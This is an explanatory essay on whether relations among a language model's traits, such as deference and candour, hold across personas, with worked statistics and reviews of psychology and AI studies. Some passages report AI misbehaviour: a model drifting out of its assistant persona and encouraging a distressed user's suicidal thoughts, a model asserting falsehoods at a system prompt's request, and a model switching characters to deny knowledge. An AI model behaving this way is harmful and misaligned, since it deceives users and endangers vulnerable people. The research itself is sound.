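# Do relations among a language model's traits stay the same when its persona changes?

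## Trait levels, trait relations and personas

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Some models recommend the bold option more readily than others, some give way as soon as a user objects, and some will tell a user outright that a business plan is bad. Researchers use "trait" or "disposition" to mean a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. The trait level is how strongly a model shows one trait under given conditions. These terms describe behavior and don't imply that a model has feelings.

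One model can also present many characters. A bank can instruct it to act as a brisk financial adviser, and a school can instruct it to act as a patient tutor. The character a model presents is its persona, and a chat model's default persona is the assistant character it presents when nobody asks for another. Trait levels change with the persona, as expected, since an instruction to be brisk should make the model brisker. The pattern of relations among several traits is their joint structure, and it is much less obvious whether this changes too. For example, a model in its default persona may be least candid in the situations where it is most deferential, and the same may or may not be true when it acts as the brisk adviser.

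Three example traits are risk tolerance (readiness to accept a chance of loss for a larger gain), deference (readiness to go along with what the user wants or believes) and candour (readiness to state an unwelcome truth).

### Scoring a disposition

Researchers can't observe a disposition directly, so they estimate it from many responses. Personality psychologists sort this evidence by source into self-reports, informants' reports and observed behavior, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same categories to models.

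Questionnaires take the least effort. The model rates its agreement with statements about itself on a numbered scale, and the scorer averages the ratings. A good questionnaire includes statements that point in opposite directions. For neuroticism, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give the pair "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a five-point scale, the scorer subtracts ratings of the second kind of statement from 6. A model that answers 4 to everything would score 4 and look neurotic if the questionnaire used only the first kind. With an equal mix it scores 3, the midpoint, which is right for a model whose answers don't depend on the content. Meyer and colleagues call this way of answering a response bias, and in the 56 models they tested it accounted for most of the differences in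 personality scores. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) identifies another weakness, which is that the wording reveals the trait under test, so a model can give the socially approved answer.

Choice tasks avoid asking the model about itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, adapted several from experiments on people. Their risk task is a card game in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards bring gains and bad cards bring losses, so turning over more cards means taking more risk. In the deference task, the model answers a moral dilemma alone, then answers it again after the user gives a contrary opinion, and is scored on whether it switches. The honesty task compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right, which is narrower than candour as defined above. Choice tasks need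 the same balancing as questionnaires. If the risky lottery is always labelled B, a model that merely favours the letter B will appear to seek risk.

The third method lets the model reply freely and has a second model, the judge, rate the reply. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) scored 24 traits from 0 to 100 this way. Their judge first rated whether a reply contained any evidence about the trait, and they discarded replies that scored below 50 on that question.

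In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave the judge an easier task. They turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two opposed courses of action written in advance, and the judge only decided which one a reply recommended. In one request, the user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human annotators preferred to wait, but xAI's model Grok 4 advised booking at once. The score for each request is the share of 20 replies that recommend the action showing the trait, so 15 replies in favour of booking would count as 75% impulsive.

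Questionnaires and tests of behavior can give different results for the same model. On the questionnaire, all 25 models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested scored in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. Yet on requests where human opinion was divided, most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. So, without further evidence, a correlation among questionnaire answers doesn't show that the corresponding actions are correlated.

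### Correlations and factors

A correlation coefficient, written *r*, expresses how closely two sets of scores move together. Suppose a tester puts a model in five situations. Deference comes out at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and candour in the same five situations at 80, 60, 70, 50 and 40. Both average 60. The tester takes each score's distance from its average, multiplies the two distances within each situation, adds up the products, and divides by a term that removes the units:

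*r* = Σ(*d* − mean *d*)(*c* − mean *c*) / √[Σ(*d* − mean *d*)² × Σ(*c* − mean *c*)²]

Here *d* is deference and *c* is candour. The products add up to −900 and each sum of squares is 1,000, so *r* = −900/1,000 = −0.9. The coefficient runs from −1 (one trait falls along a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. Five situations are far too few for a real test, but they are enough to show the most important point, which is that adding 15 to every candour score leaves *r* at −0.9. The average also rises by 15, so each score's distance from it stays the same.

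A correlation matrix is a grid with every trait listed along both edges and the correlation of each pair in the cells. The 24 traits in Hunter and colleagues' battery make 276 distinct pairs, too many to take in, so researchers look for a shorter description. A factor is an unobserved variable that accounts for correlations among measures, and a loading is how strongly a measure depends on the factor. In the simplest case, with one factor and standardised scores, the correlation of two traits is the product of their loadings. For example, a factor named "independence" might have loadings of 0.5 for risk tolerance, 0.8 for candour and −0.6 for deference. The correlations would then be 0.40 between risk tolerance and candour, −0.30 between risk tolerance and deference, and −0.48 between deference and candour.

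Zhao and colleagues analysed the real behaviour of 80 models working on tasks such as programming and research. They kept 79 features of action and language that reliably distinguished the models, and averaged each feature for each model. Factor analysis of the correlations between these averages produced six factors. The researchers interpreted which features load together and named the factors accordingly, with names such as "planful", "talkative" and "energetic". These factors should not be mistaken for the human traits they resemble. For example, the correlation between "energetic" and the models' self-reported extraversion was 0.07. All these correlations are across models. Correlations across situations or across one model's personas are different quantities, as is the effect that deliberately changing one trait has on another.

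### Base models, assistants and ways of setting a persona

Developers build a chat model in two stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first, pretraining, as training the model to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. The resulting base model must in some way keep track of what each character in a story wants and tends to do in order to continue the story well. The simulator view starts from this observation and holds that traits belong to the characters a model plays. In the second stage, post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the model more likely to produce helpful and accurate assistant replies. A model trained this way to follow requests is called an instruction-tuned model.

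Han and colleagues gave questionnaires to six base models and to the instruction-tuned version of each. The tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness and about one lower on neuroticism. Among tuned models, self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals) fell steeply as neuroticism rose, while among base models the two had no reliable relation. This looks like a change in trait relations, but the base models' answers also varied more from one run to the next, and noise alone weakens correlations.

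The question makes sense only if "persona" means something more precise than "way of talking". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the characteristics of one speaker that persist from document to document, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour. By this definition, a model that defers to a doctor and argues with a teenager has not necessarily changed persona.

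Developers and users can set a persona in several ways, and the most lasting is training. Minder and colleagues added short first-person reflections to about a tenth of the pretraining documents, written in the voice of the assistant they wanted. They then used post-training to attach that voice to the assistant. Training can also shift the persona indirectly. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained further on stories about human characters took on some of those characters' traits when acting as the assistant, although the stories did not describe the assistant.

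A quicker method is to use a system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, often including a role description. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and asked each role 240 questions. A judge labelled each reply as fully in the role, partly in it or not in it. Experiments on trait relations need a similar check, because a model that ignores its assigned role stays in its default persona, and its trait relations will look stable only because the persona hasn't changed.

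Example dialogue also works. Marks and colleagues describe an early way to make a base model behave like an assistant, by opening the prompt with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful. Hunter and colleagues used eight examples to raise a chosen trait. Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect unintentionally. Lu and colleagues simulated a long conversation between a user in emotional distress and Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model. The model drifted away from its assistant persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

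### Changed levels and changed relations

In this example with invented numbers, a tester scores one model on all three traits in each of 200 situations, then repeats the test with the model in two other personas.

| | Default assistant | Eager recruit | Loyal lieutenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk tolerance | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Average deference | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Average candour | 60 | 70 | 60 |
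| *r*, risk tolerance and deference | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| *r*, risk tolerance and candour | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| *r*, deference and candour | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.48 |

The eager recruit persona takes more risks than the default assistant and is more deferential and more candid, but the correlations among these traits are the same. Like the default assistant, it is least candid when it is most deferential.

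The lieutenant has the same average trait levels as the default persona, so a report that listed only those levels would show no difference between the two. But the lieutenant is frank with the commander whose orders it follows and tight-lipped with everyone else, so deference and candour now rise together. In the five-situation example, rearranging the same candour scores into the order 40, 60, 50, 70, 80 keeps the mean at 60 but changes *r* from −0.9 to +0.9.

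The single "independence" factor reproduces the default correlations exactly, but because of the reversal, no single factor can reproduce the lieutenant's. With one factor, each correlation is the product of two traits' loadings, so the product of all three correlations is a square and cannot be negative. The product of the lieutenant's correlations is negative. One could still easily compute an "independence" score for that persona, but it would no longer summarise the three traits.

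### What developers stand to get wrong

Model developers sell access to other companies, which write their own system prompts. When OpenAI presented an earlier version of its Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), it told developers and users that they could customise behaviour within limits the company sets. No model developer can test every trait under every prompt that customers will write. Anyone who relies on the tests is therefore extrapolating to untested prompts, and often to untested traits.

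Trait levels change with the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for the model without a system prompt and with the one used on the company's own site, claude.ai. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests without the prompt and 99.53% with it. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, it handled 60% appropriately without the prompt and 94% with it. These results are reassuring about claude.ai, but less so for customers who use a different prompt.

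Anthropic also runs a separate, broader audit of about 4,100 sessions, in which an investigator model can write system prompts for the model under test and a judge scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. These scores could in principle be used to calculate correlations as well as averages, although many of the dimensions never come up in a given session. Anthropic also found that the model complied more often than its recent predecessors with system prompts asking it to assert falsehoods it considered low in harm. In those cases, the model is less candid with the user because it defers to the customer who wrote the prompt.

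In the invented example, a wrong extrapolation from the default persona could make a company's screening fail. Suppose both traits have a standard deviation of 15, and the company looks for replies that lack candour by flagging the most deferential ones, because deference is cheaper to score. In the default persona, a reply with a deference score of 75 has an expected candour of about 53, below the average of 60, so the flag is useful. Under the lieutenant's system prompt, a reply with the same deference score has an expected candour of about 67, and the screen misses the evasive replies. With the eager recruit, the company would only have to shift its threshold to match the new averages. With the lieutenant, rechecking the averages would not reveal the problem, and the company would have to score both traits in the same situations under the new prompt to find it.

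## Four kinds of trait relation and how an experiment separates them

The screen for evasive replies failed under the lieutenant's prompt because of how deference and candour vary together across situations while the model keeps one persona. This is called within-persona structure. To estimate it, a tester scores both traits in many situations, with one model in one persona, and correlates the two sets of scores. To find out whether it is stable, the tester repeats this in other personas and compares the correlations.

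Between-persona structure is how traits vary together across the personas that one model plays. To measure it, the tester averages each persona's traits over situations and correlates the averages across personas, so each persona contributes one data point. If the more deferential personas are also the more candid ones, the correlation is positive, regardless of how the two traits vary across situations within each persona. Because this structure exists only across a set of personas, one can ask whether it is the same for another model or another set, but not whether it stays the same when the persona changes.

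Between-model structure is how traits vary together across models in the same persona. The six factors that Zhao and colleagues found in the behaviour of 80 models are an example. Measuring this structure requires many models, and a tester can check whether it is stable by putting all of them into a second persona and repeating the analysis.

Spillover is the change in one trait when someone deliberately raises or lowers another. Measuring it requires an intervention and a comparison without it. For example, if an instruction raises a model's average deference by 20 points and its candour falls by 5, the spillover is −0.25 points of candour per point of deference. A correlation isn't enough to measure spillover, because distressed users might make a model both more deferential and less candid even if changing one trait had no effect on the other. Spillover also has a direction, so raising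 deference could lower candour even if raising candour doesn't change deference.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) collected similar data in *From Representations to Behaviors*. In one 8-billion-parameter model, they found an internal feature associated with each of five personality traits, and strengthened or weakened each feature while the model wrote. On a test of social abilities, the same interventions improved the model's performance on some abilities and worsened it on others. Repeating the interventions with the model in several personas would test whether these side effects are stable.

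### The crossed design

One experiment can supply the data for all three kinds of correlation if the tester runs every model with every persona in every situation, several times each. With 10 models, 20 personas, 50 situations and 5 runs of each combination, this comes to 50,000 replies. Measuring spillover requires repeating the whole experiment with the intervention in place.

The crossing matters because personas tend to come with their own subject matter. If the financial adviser gets only questions about money and the tutor gets only questions about homework, a difference in their trait relations may be due to the questions. Giving both personas the same 50 situations rules out this explanation, although some situations will be odd for one of them.

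Repeated runs are necessary because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models and people the same personality questionnaires repeatedly, and the models' scores varied significantly more (*A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*). A judge that scores both traits from one reply may also link them by accident, since a curt reply can look both candid and undeferential. With several runs, the tester can pair the deference score from one run with the candour score from another, so that chance features of a single reply don't affect the covariance.

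Although there are 50,000 replies, the correlation across models rests on only 10 points. A measured correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to 0.86, and more replies per model would barely narrow it. For the same correlation across 50 situations, the interval would be about 0.26 to 0.68. A tester who cares mainly about within-persona structure should therefore use the budget to test more situations.

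### Splitting the scores and their covariance

Let *y* be the list of trait scores for one reply. In the crossed design, it is a sum of six terms, each of them also a list with one number per trait:

*y* = *μ* + *M* + *P* + *MP* + *S* + *e*

*μ* is the overall average. *M* is how far the model's average lies from *μ*, and *P* is how far the persona's average lies from it. *MP*, the model-by-persona term, is the part of this model's average in this persona that *M* and *P* don't account for. *S* is how far the model departs from that average in the given situation, and *e* is the remaining departure in a single run.

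In an example with deference alone, the overall average is 55. One model averages 5 points above this and the eager recruit persona averages 12 above it, so the model should average 72 as the recruit. It actually averages 75, so *MP* is +3. In a situation where the user is a senior officer, it averages 83, so *S* is +8. One run in that situation scores 81, so *e* is −2, and the terms add up to 55 + 5 + 12 + 3 + 8 − 2 = 81.

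The covariance of two traits is the average of the products that go into *r*, before division by the two standard deviations. A covariance matrix lists every trait's variance on the diagonal and every pair's covariance elsewhere. When the design is balanced, the products of different terms cancel out, and the total splits exactly:

Cov(*y*) = Cov(*M*) + Cov(*P*) + Cov(*MP*) + Cov(*S*) + Cov(*e*)

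This way of dividing scores by their sources goes back to the generalisability theory of Lee Cronbach and colleagues. Poropat and Corr (2015), in *Thinking Bigger*, recommend a similar approach for combining research on differences between people and research on processes within them in one framework.

Within-persona structure comes from Cov(*S*). Between-persona structure in one model comes from *P* + *MP*, the terms by which its persona averages differ, and between-model structure in one persona comes from *M* + *MP*. If the model-by-persona term *MP* is large, traits may be related differently across one model's personas than across another model's versions of the same personas.

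The split can hide differences in trait relations between personas, because Cov(*S*) is an average over all combinations of model and persona. In the earlier example, deference and candour correlated at −0.48 in the default persona and +0.48 in the lieutenant. With equal standard deviations, the two covariances average to zero, so the traits would appear unrelated. To detect the reversal, the tester must keep a separate covariance matrix for each persona and test whether the matrices are equal.

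### How pooling reverses a sign

A tester who pools the scores from all personas before correlating them can get the wrong sign. Suppose one model plays three personas, each in the same number of situations. Their average scores for deference and candour are (20, 30), (50, 50) and (80, 70). Within each persona, both traits have a standard deviation of 10 and the correlation between them is −0.60.

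Within a persona, each trait's variance is 10² = 100, and the covariance is −0.60 × 10 × 10 = −60. The variances and covariance are the same in all three personas, so these are also the averages.

Across the three personas, the average is (20 + 50 + 80)/3 = 50 for deference and (30 + 50 + 70)/3 = 50 for candour. The personas differ from these averages by −30, 0 and +30 on deference and by −20, 0 and +20 on candour. The between-persona variances are (900 + 0 + 900)/3 = 600 for deference and (400 + 0 + 400)/3 ≈ 266.7 for candour. The between-persona covariance is [(−30 × −20) + 0 + (30 × 20)]/3 = 400.

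Adding the two parts gives the pooled values:

| | Variance of deference | Variance of candour | Covariance | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within personas | 100 | 100 | −60 | −0.60 |
| Between personas | 600 | 266.7 | +400 | +1.00 |
| Pooled | 700 | 366.7 | +340 | +0.67 |

The pooled correlation is 340/√(700 × 366.7) ≈ +0.67. A reader who took it at face value would conclude that this model is most candid when it is most deferential, which is false in all three personas. It also underestimates the between-persona correlation, which is exactly 1 because the three pairs of averages lie on a straight line.

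The pooled correlation also depends on which personas the tester chose. If the model had behaved the same way within each persona but the personas' averages had been half as far from the centre, at (35, 40), (50, 50) and (65, 60), the between-persona covariance would be 100 and the pooled correlation only about +0.20.

The usual remedy is to subtract each persona's own averages before pooling. Here this recovers the within-persona correlation of −0.60, but only because all three personas share it. If one persona's correlation were +0.60 instead, the average covariance would be (−60 − 60 + 60)/3 = −20 and the centred correlation would be −0.20, which matches none of the personas.

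### What psychologists found in people

Personality psychologists have faced the same problem for decades. They usually separate differences between people from variation within one person over time. The analogy with language models is loose, because a person could correspond to a model or to one of its personas, but studies of people show how much trait relations can differ between these two levels in real data.

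Borkenau and Ostendorf (1998), in *The Big Five as states*, asked 22 students to rate themselves on 30 items every day for 90 days. The items measured the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe differences between people: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. For each student, they correlated the items across the 90 days, extracted factors, and rotated them to match the factors found between people as closely as possible. The match was substantial when they first averaged the correlations over all the students, but worse for individual students. Some of that shortfall may be noise, since 90 days of ratings from one person give unreliable factors. However, rotating towards a target makes any match look better.

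Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, re-analysed three of these students' daily ratings on 12 items for extraversion and agreeableness. For every pair of students, the best-fitting model gave the items the same loadings. But one student's agreeableness carried over from one day to the next, another student had no carry-over in either trait, and in the third, both traits depended on the levels of both over the previous two days. Three students with unusually tidy data are weak evidence about people in general. Still, the case illustrates how items can measure the same traits in everyone while the relations among those traits differ.

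Peter Molenaar argued that results about a population need not apply to its members. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, he and Campbell base this argument on mathematical results about ergodic processes, in which following one person for a long time gives the same statistics as observing many people on a few occasions. Adolf and colleagues explain that this requires the same statistical model to hold for every person at every time. People rarely meet this condition, and personas designed to have different average trait levels violate it. A correlation across personas therefore can't replace a correlation within one, so a tester has to measure both.

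The relation between two traits across people can even have the opposite sign from the relation within one person. *It depends how you look at it*, by Beckmann, Wood and Minbashian, found this in 115 managers at large Australian companies. Several times a day over several weeks, the managers used handheld computers to rate how tense, frustrated or stressed they felt and how hard and systematically they were working. Managers who were more neurotic on average were less conscientious on average, in line with earlier research, which puts the correlation between people at about −0.52. But a given manager tended to work harder and more systematically when feeling more tense, frustrated or stressed. Deadlines are a plausible explanation, since they can make a person both more stressed and more diligent.

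*Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* (2022) reports that a five-factor structure fitted daily ratings well both between and within people, in three samples totaling 1,041 participants. This conflicts with the managers' results less than it seems to, because the managers' momentary ratings also formed the two expected factors, neuroticism and conscientiousness, and only the correlation between them changed sign. Finding the same factors in two personas therefore doesn't show that the traits are related in the same way.

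### Distributions, if-then profiles and self-presentation

A trait score summarises behaviour that varies a great deal. William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as the whole distribution of a person's behaviour over time. His paper *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* describes studies in which people rated their current behaviour several times a day for a few weeks. The typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than people's averages differed from each other. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another. This suggests that a language model's persona averages could be stable even when single replies look erratic, provided that each average covers many situations.

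Fleeson's distributions don't show which situations produce which behaviour. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, report a study that recorded this. Observers followed children aged 7 to 13 through a six-week summer camp, for an average of 167 hours per child, and noted how each child reacted in five situations: a peer teased or threatened them, a peer approached them in a friendly way, an adult praised them, an adult warned them, or an adult gave them time out. The researchers standardised the scores within each situation to remove the reactions common to all the children, which left each child's if-then profile. For example, one child was unusually verbally aggressive when an adult gave a warning, and another when a peer was friendly.

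The correlation between a child's profiles on two sets of occasions averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. These correlations are moderate, but all were statistically significant. If a trait were only an average level plus noise, they would average zero.

If-then profiles also explain how trait relations can change while trait levels stay the same. Within-persona structure summarises how closely the profiles for different traits match. The lieutenant's profiles for deference and candour, for example, both peak with the commander. But the correlation between two traits depends on the mix of situations in the test, so a tester who included no conversations with the commander could miss the pattern that sets the lieutenant apart.

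A motive to look good can also alter trait relations. Beckmann and colleagues review the argument that people who want to make a good impression, such as job applicants, may inflate their ratings on all the Big Five at once (with neuroticism reversed into emotional stability). If every applicant added the same amount, average scores would rise but the correlations would stay the same. Correlations can change when applicants differ in how much they inflate their scores. Suppose two traits are unrelated, each with a variance of 100, and each applicant adds the same amount to both scores, with a variance of 50 across applicants. The covariance becomes 50 and each variance 150, so the traits now correlate at 50/150 ≈ 0.33, and a factor analysis could pick up self-presentation as a separate factor. Beckmann and colleagues cite a finding that fits this account, in which the Big Five were closer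 to independent in ratings combined from the person, peers and parents than in ratings from any single source. The same could happen across situations if a persona led a model to describe itself favourably in some of them.

### Trait-and-state models applied to prompted personas

Harry and Feng (2026) applied this tradition to language models in *Personas Are Not People*, to find out whether personas based on real people vary across situations as those people do. They started from latent state-trait theory, which divides behaviour into a stable level, a response to the situation and noise. They added an identity state, which is the role a situation brings out in someone, such as parent or employee.

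The main test used three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, written in different forums and scored on the Big Five and 21 other dimensions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then simulated the users under three conditions. The prompt gave a fixed persona in the first condition and added a mention of the context in the second. In the third, a separate step chose an identity state for each user in each forum, and the model acted out that state.

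Harry and Feng compared the share of variance due to stable differences between people. It was about 1% in the real posts and 91% with fixed personas, and mentioning the context lowered the latter only to 80%. With identity states it averaged 28.5%, which looks somewhat closer to the real posts than it should because the average includes an estimate of −25% for neuroticism. A share can't be negative, but the correction for noise can produce a negative estimate. Counting it as zero raises the average to about 33%.

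The human figure may also be too low, because three Reddit posts may reveal little about a person's stable tendencies. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, a study of more than 900 people over six days, found a higher share of 16% to 26%, depending on the trait. Even compared with these higher figures, the fixed personas are far too uniform across situations.

Harry and Feng also proved a limit on fixed personas. They took a person's behaviour in a context and subtracted the person's average, the context's average and the reaction typical of that type of person. If neither the persona description nor the choice of context carries information about the remainder, a simulation's output can't correlate with it, however large the model. This limits how well a simulation can match a particular person, but a fixed persona can still react differently to different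 situations. In the Reddit test, the correlation with the remainder was close to zero in all three conditions, including the one with identity states, so the test doesn't show that identity states do better on this measure.

In a second test, Harry and Feng simulated a survey in which Black adults in the United States rated advertisements for a clinical trial. Fixed personas matched the published direction of five of the six interactions between the advertisement's theme and the respondent's trust in the healthcare system. After the researchers added one sentence about the theme to the prompt, the personas matched none. A crossed experiment should therefore include several wordings of each persona, because with only one, researchers could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of persona.

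Harry and Feng split the variance of one trait at a time, so their results don't include the covariances among traits and can't show whether trait relations were stable. They do show why pooling is especially risky with prompted personas. If two traits have the same between-persona share of variance, *k*, their pooled correlation is *k* times the between-persona correlation plus (1 − *k*) times the within-persona correlation. Suppose the between-persona correlation is +0.50 and the within-persona correlation is −0.60. At a share of 20%, typical of people's daily ratings, the pooled correlation is −0.38 and mostly reflects variation within persons. At the 91% found for fixed personas, it is +0.40 and barely reflects the negative relation within each persona.

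## What rival accounts predict when the persona changes

There are at least five accounts of where a model's traits come from, and most of them can accommodate both stable and changing trait relations across personas, depending on the kind of relation and on how the tester sets the persona. So if a crossed experiment found the same correlation between deference and candour in twenty personas, that would not show that the relation belongs to the network and that personas change only surface behaviour. Nor would a correlation that varied across personas show that the model has no traits of its own and merely plays characters.

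### The simulator view

On the simulator view, a language model is to its characters roughly what the laws of physics are to the things they govern. The same laws govern a timid person and a bold one, but the timidity and boldness belong to the people. Likewise, a network trained only to predict text can continue the speech of a character with any goals, and those goals belong to the character.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. They compare this to twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. A model gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, but if the guesser gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the model will sometimes name different objects that all fit. Similarly, a prompt leaves a range of characters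 open, and each further reply narrows it. Shanahan and colleagues conclude only that a base model has no authentic voice underneath its roles, and say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after fine-tuning.

The view predicts that within-persona structure will change to suit the character. A courtier defers to certain people and hides bad news from them, so candour should fall in situations where deference rises. A blunt sergeant obeys officers but speaks plainly to everyone, so the correlation between deference and candour should be close to zero. A model that produced the same correlation for both characters would be portraying at least one of them badly.

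A character's candour can depend on very specific features of the situation. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a base model playing a dishonest car dealer. If the model stays in character, it will lie about the car's age to a customer who knows the mileage but not the age, and about the mileage to a customer who knows the age but not the mileage. An honest dealer's candour wouldn't depend on what the customer already knew.

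Between-persona structure is a different matter, because a faithful simulator takes it from the training text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the distribution of human replies as a mixture over speakers:

*p*(*u* | *c*) = ∫ *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *c*) d*z*

Here *u* is the next utterance, *c* is the conversation so far, and *z* is the speaker's state, including traits, beliefs and goals. One can read the formula as picking a speaker who fits the conversation, then picking something that speaker would say. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to what people wrote. With enough training on representative text, the model's distribution therefore approaches the human one, including which traits tend to occur together in the same speaker.

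Shared training data can produce stable structure among traits. Suppose that in the human record courtiers average 80 for deference and 30 for candour, sergeants 70 and 60, landlords 30 and 50, and critics 20 and 80. The correlation between the two traits across these four characters is −0.71. Every model that has learned the record well will reproduce these averages, and therefore the correlation, regardless of its design or which company built it. A researcher who found this correlation in ten models would learn about the record and the choice of these four characters, but nothing about dispositions in the networks. The record also includes novels and screenplays, so the correlation may depend more on how writers portray courtiers than on how courtiers behaved.

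Kang and colleagues tested the premise that base models approach the human distribution, using seven base models, the instruction-tuned version of each, and conversations from five collections. If a model has learned the human distribution, it should give real human replies about the same probability per word fragment as its own. The base models nearly did this, but the tuned models gave human replies much lower probabilities than their own. The result supports the shared-data argument for base models, although getting the words about right doesn't guarantee getting the correlations among traits right. The argument is weaker for the tuned models that most people use.

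If a model is a simulator, spillover from one trait to others should depend on the persona. An instruction to be more deferential should shift the model towards more deferential speakers who still fit the rest of the persona's description. This may make a courtier more evasive but leave a sergeant just as blunt.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues also describe a model with many characters, but they treat one of them, the assistant, as special. On their account, pretraining leaves the model with a probability distribution over what the assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, raising the probability of hypotheses on which the assistant would have given the rewarded reply and lowering the probability of the others.

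This gives a quantitative prediction about spillover. Suppose that after pretraining the model gives a probability of 35% each to a deferential, evasive assistant and an undeferential, candid one, and 15% each to a deferential, candid assistant and an undeferential, evasive one. The correlation between deference and candour across the possible assistants is then −0.40. A developer now rewards a deferential reply, which a deferential assistant would give 80% of the time and an undeferential one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assistant is deferential rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability that it is candid falls from 50% to 38%. With many such examples, these probabilities approach 100% and 30%.

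The model lost 0.4 points of candour for every point of deference it gained, though nobody trained it to be evasive. This ratio equals the correlation between the two traits across the possible assistants, because both traits vary equally in this example. So if training works by selecting a persona, its spillover onto other traits should follow from how traits were already correlated across the base model's personas. The spillover should also vanish if the prompt includes an explicit instruction to defer, since both candid and evasive assistants would then comply and the reply would no longer be evidence about character. Marks and colleagues cite a result of this kind for models trained to write insecure code.

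The account is harder to test on how traits relate within a persona. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the assistant is one coherent persona in every context. In their account, training still leaves a distribution over personas, and a conversation can shift it further. They also leave open how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the persona explains. Their account is therefore compatible with a correlation between traits that changes from one conversation to the next. They do claim that the assistant's traits come largely from characters in the pretraining text.

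Minder and colleagues provide some support for this. They added the reflections described earlier to the training of 3-billion-parameter models, either throughout pretraining or only near the end, and then gave all the models the same post-training. Models given the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others put learning and creativity first. The benefits shrank when the post-training dialogues didn't match the persona in the reflections, as one would expect if post-training has to pick out a character that pretraining supplied. But the experiment measured priorities among values, which could change without affecting the correlations among traits.

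The account also predicts that if developers select different assistants from largely the same set of characters, trait correlations across models in their default personas will resemble those across one base model's characters. Giving every model the same detailed persona should then remove most of the differences between models.

### Dispositions that belong to the network

A third possibility is that some dispositions belong to the network and appear in every character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network itself has goals and uses the assistant as a mask. At the other, the network is like a neutral operating system, and only the characters running on it have goals.

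The router view falls between these extremes. It holds that training adds a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. In one example, a model has learned two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, so that no character lies. A tester who didn't notice the switching would treat Alice and Bob as one persona. Part of the correlation measured within that persona would then come from differences between the two characters, and it would be stable for as long as the switching rule was.

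Marks and colleagues also tested whether the assistant's preferences appear outside its own replies. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a human user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, and had the model continue the user's message. In one version, heads meant the assistant would get a probability problem about dice, and tails meant it would be asked for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task the assistant preferred, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

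This is good evidence that the trained model is no longer a neutral predictor, but it doesn't show that the network has preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues point out that the assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, or that the model may have learned to predict stories that go the way the assistant would like. The base model's neutrality suggests that post-training created the preference, whichever explanation is right.

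*ANIMASK (2026)* measures the persona's contribution more directly, by having six models play characters in simulated stories with and without a description of the character. At roughly a quarter of the decision points, the action that fit the persona differed from the one the model would take without it. Five of the models followed the persona in 54% to 68% of these cases, but Google's Gemini did so in only 36%. So a model's own inclinations can outweigh an explicit persona fairly often. However, these results are about single actions, and a strong inclination to wait before acting, for example, need not affect how any two traits are correlated.

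Adding a constant to a trait leaves its correlations unchanged, so a network disposition can affect within-persona structure only if it varies with the situation. For example, training might make a model both more deferential and less candid with distressed users, whatever character it is playing. That should shift the within-persona correlations in the same direction in every persona. The correlations could still differ between personas, because each character contributes its own pattern.

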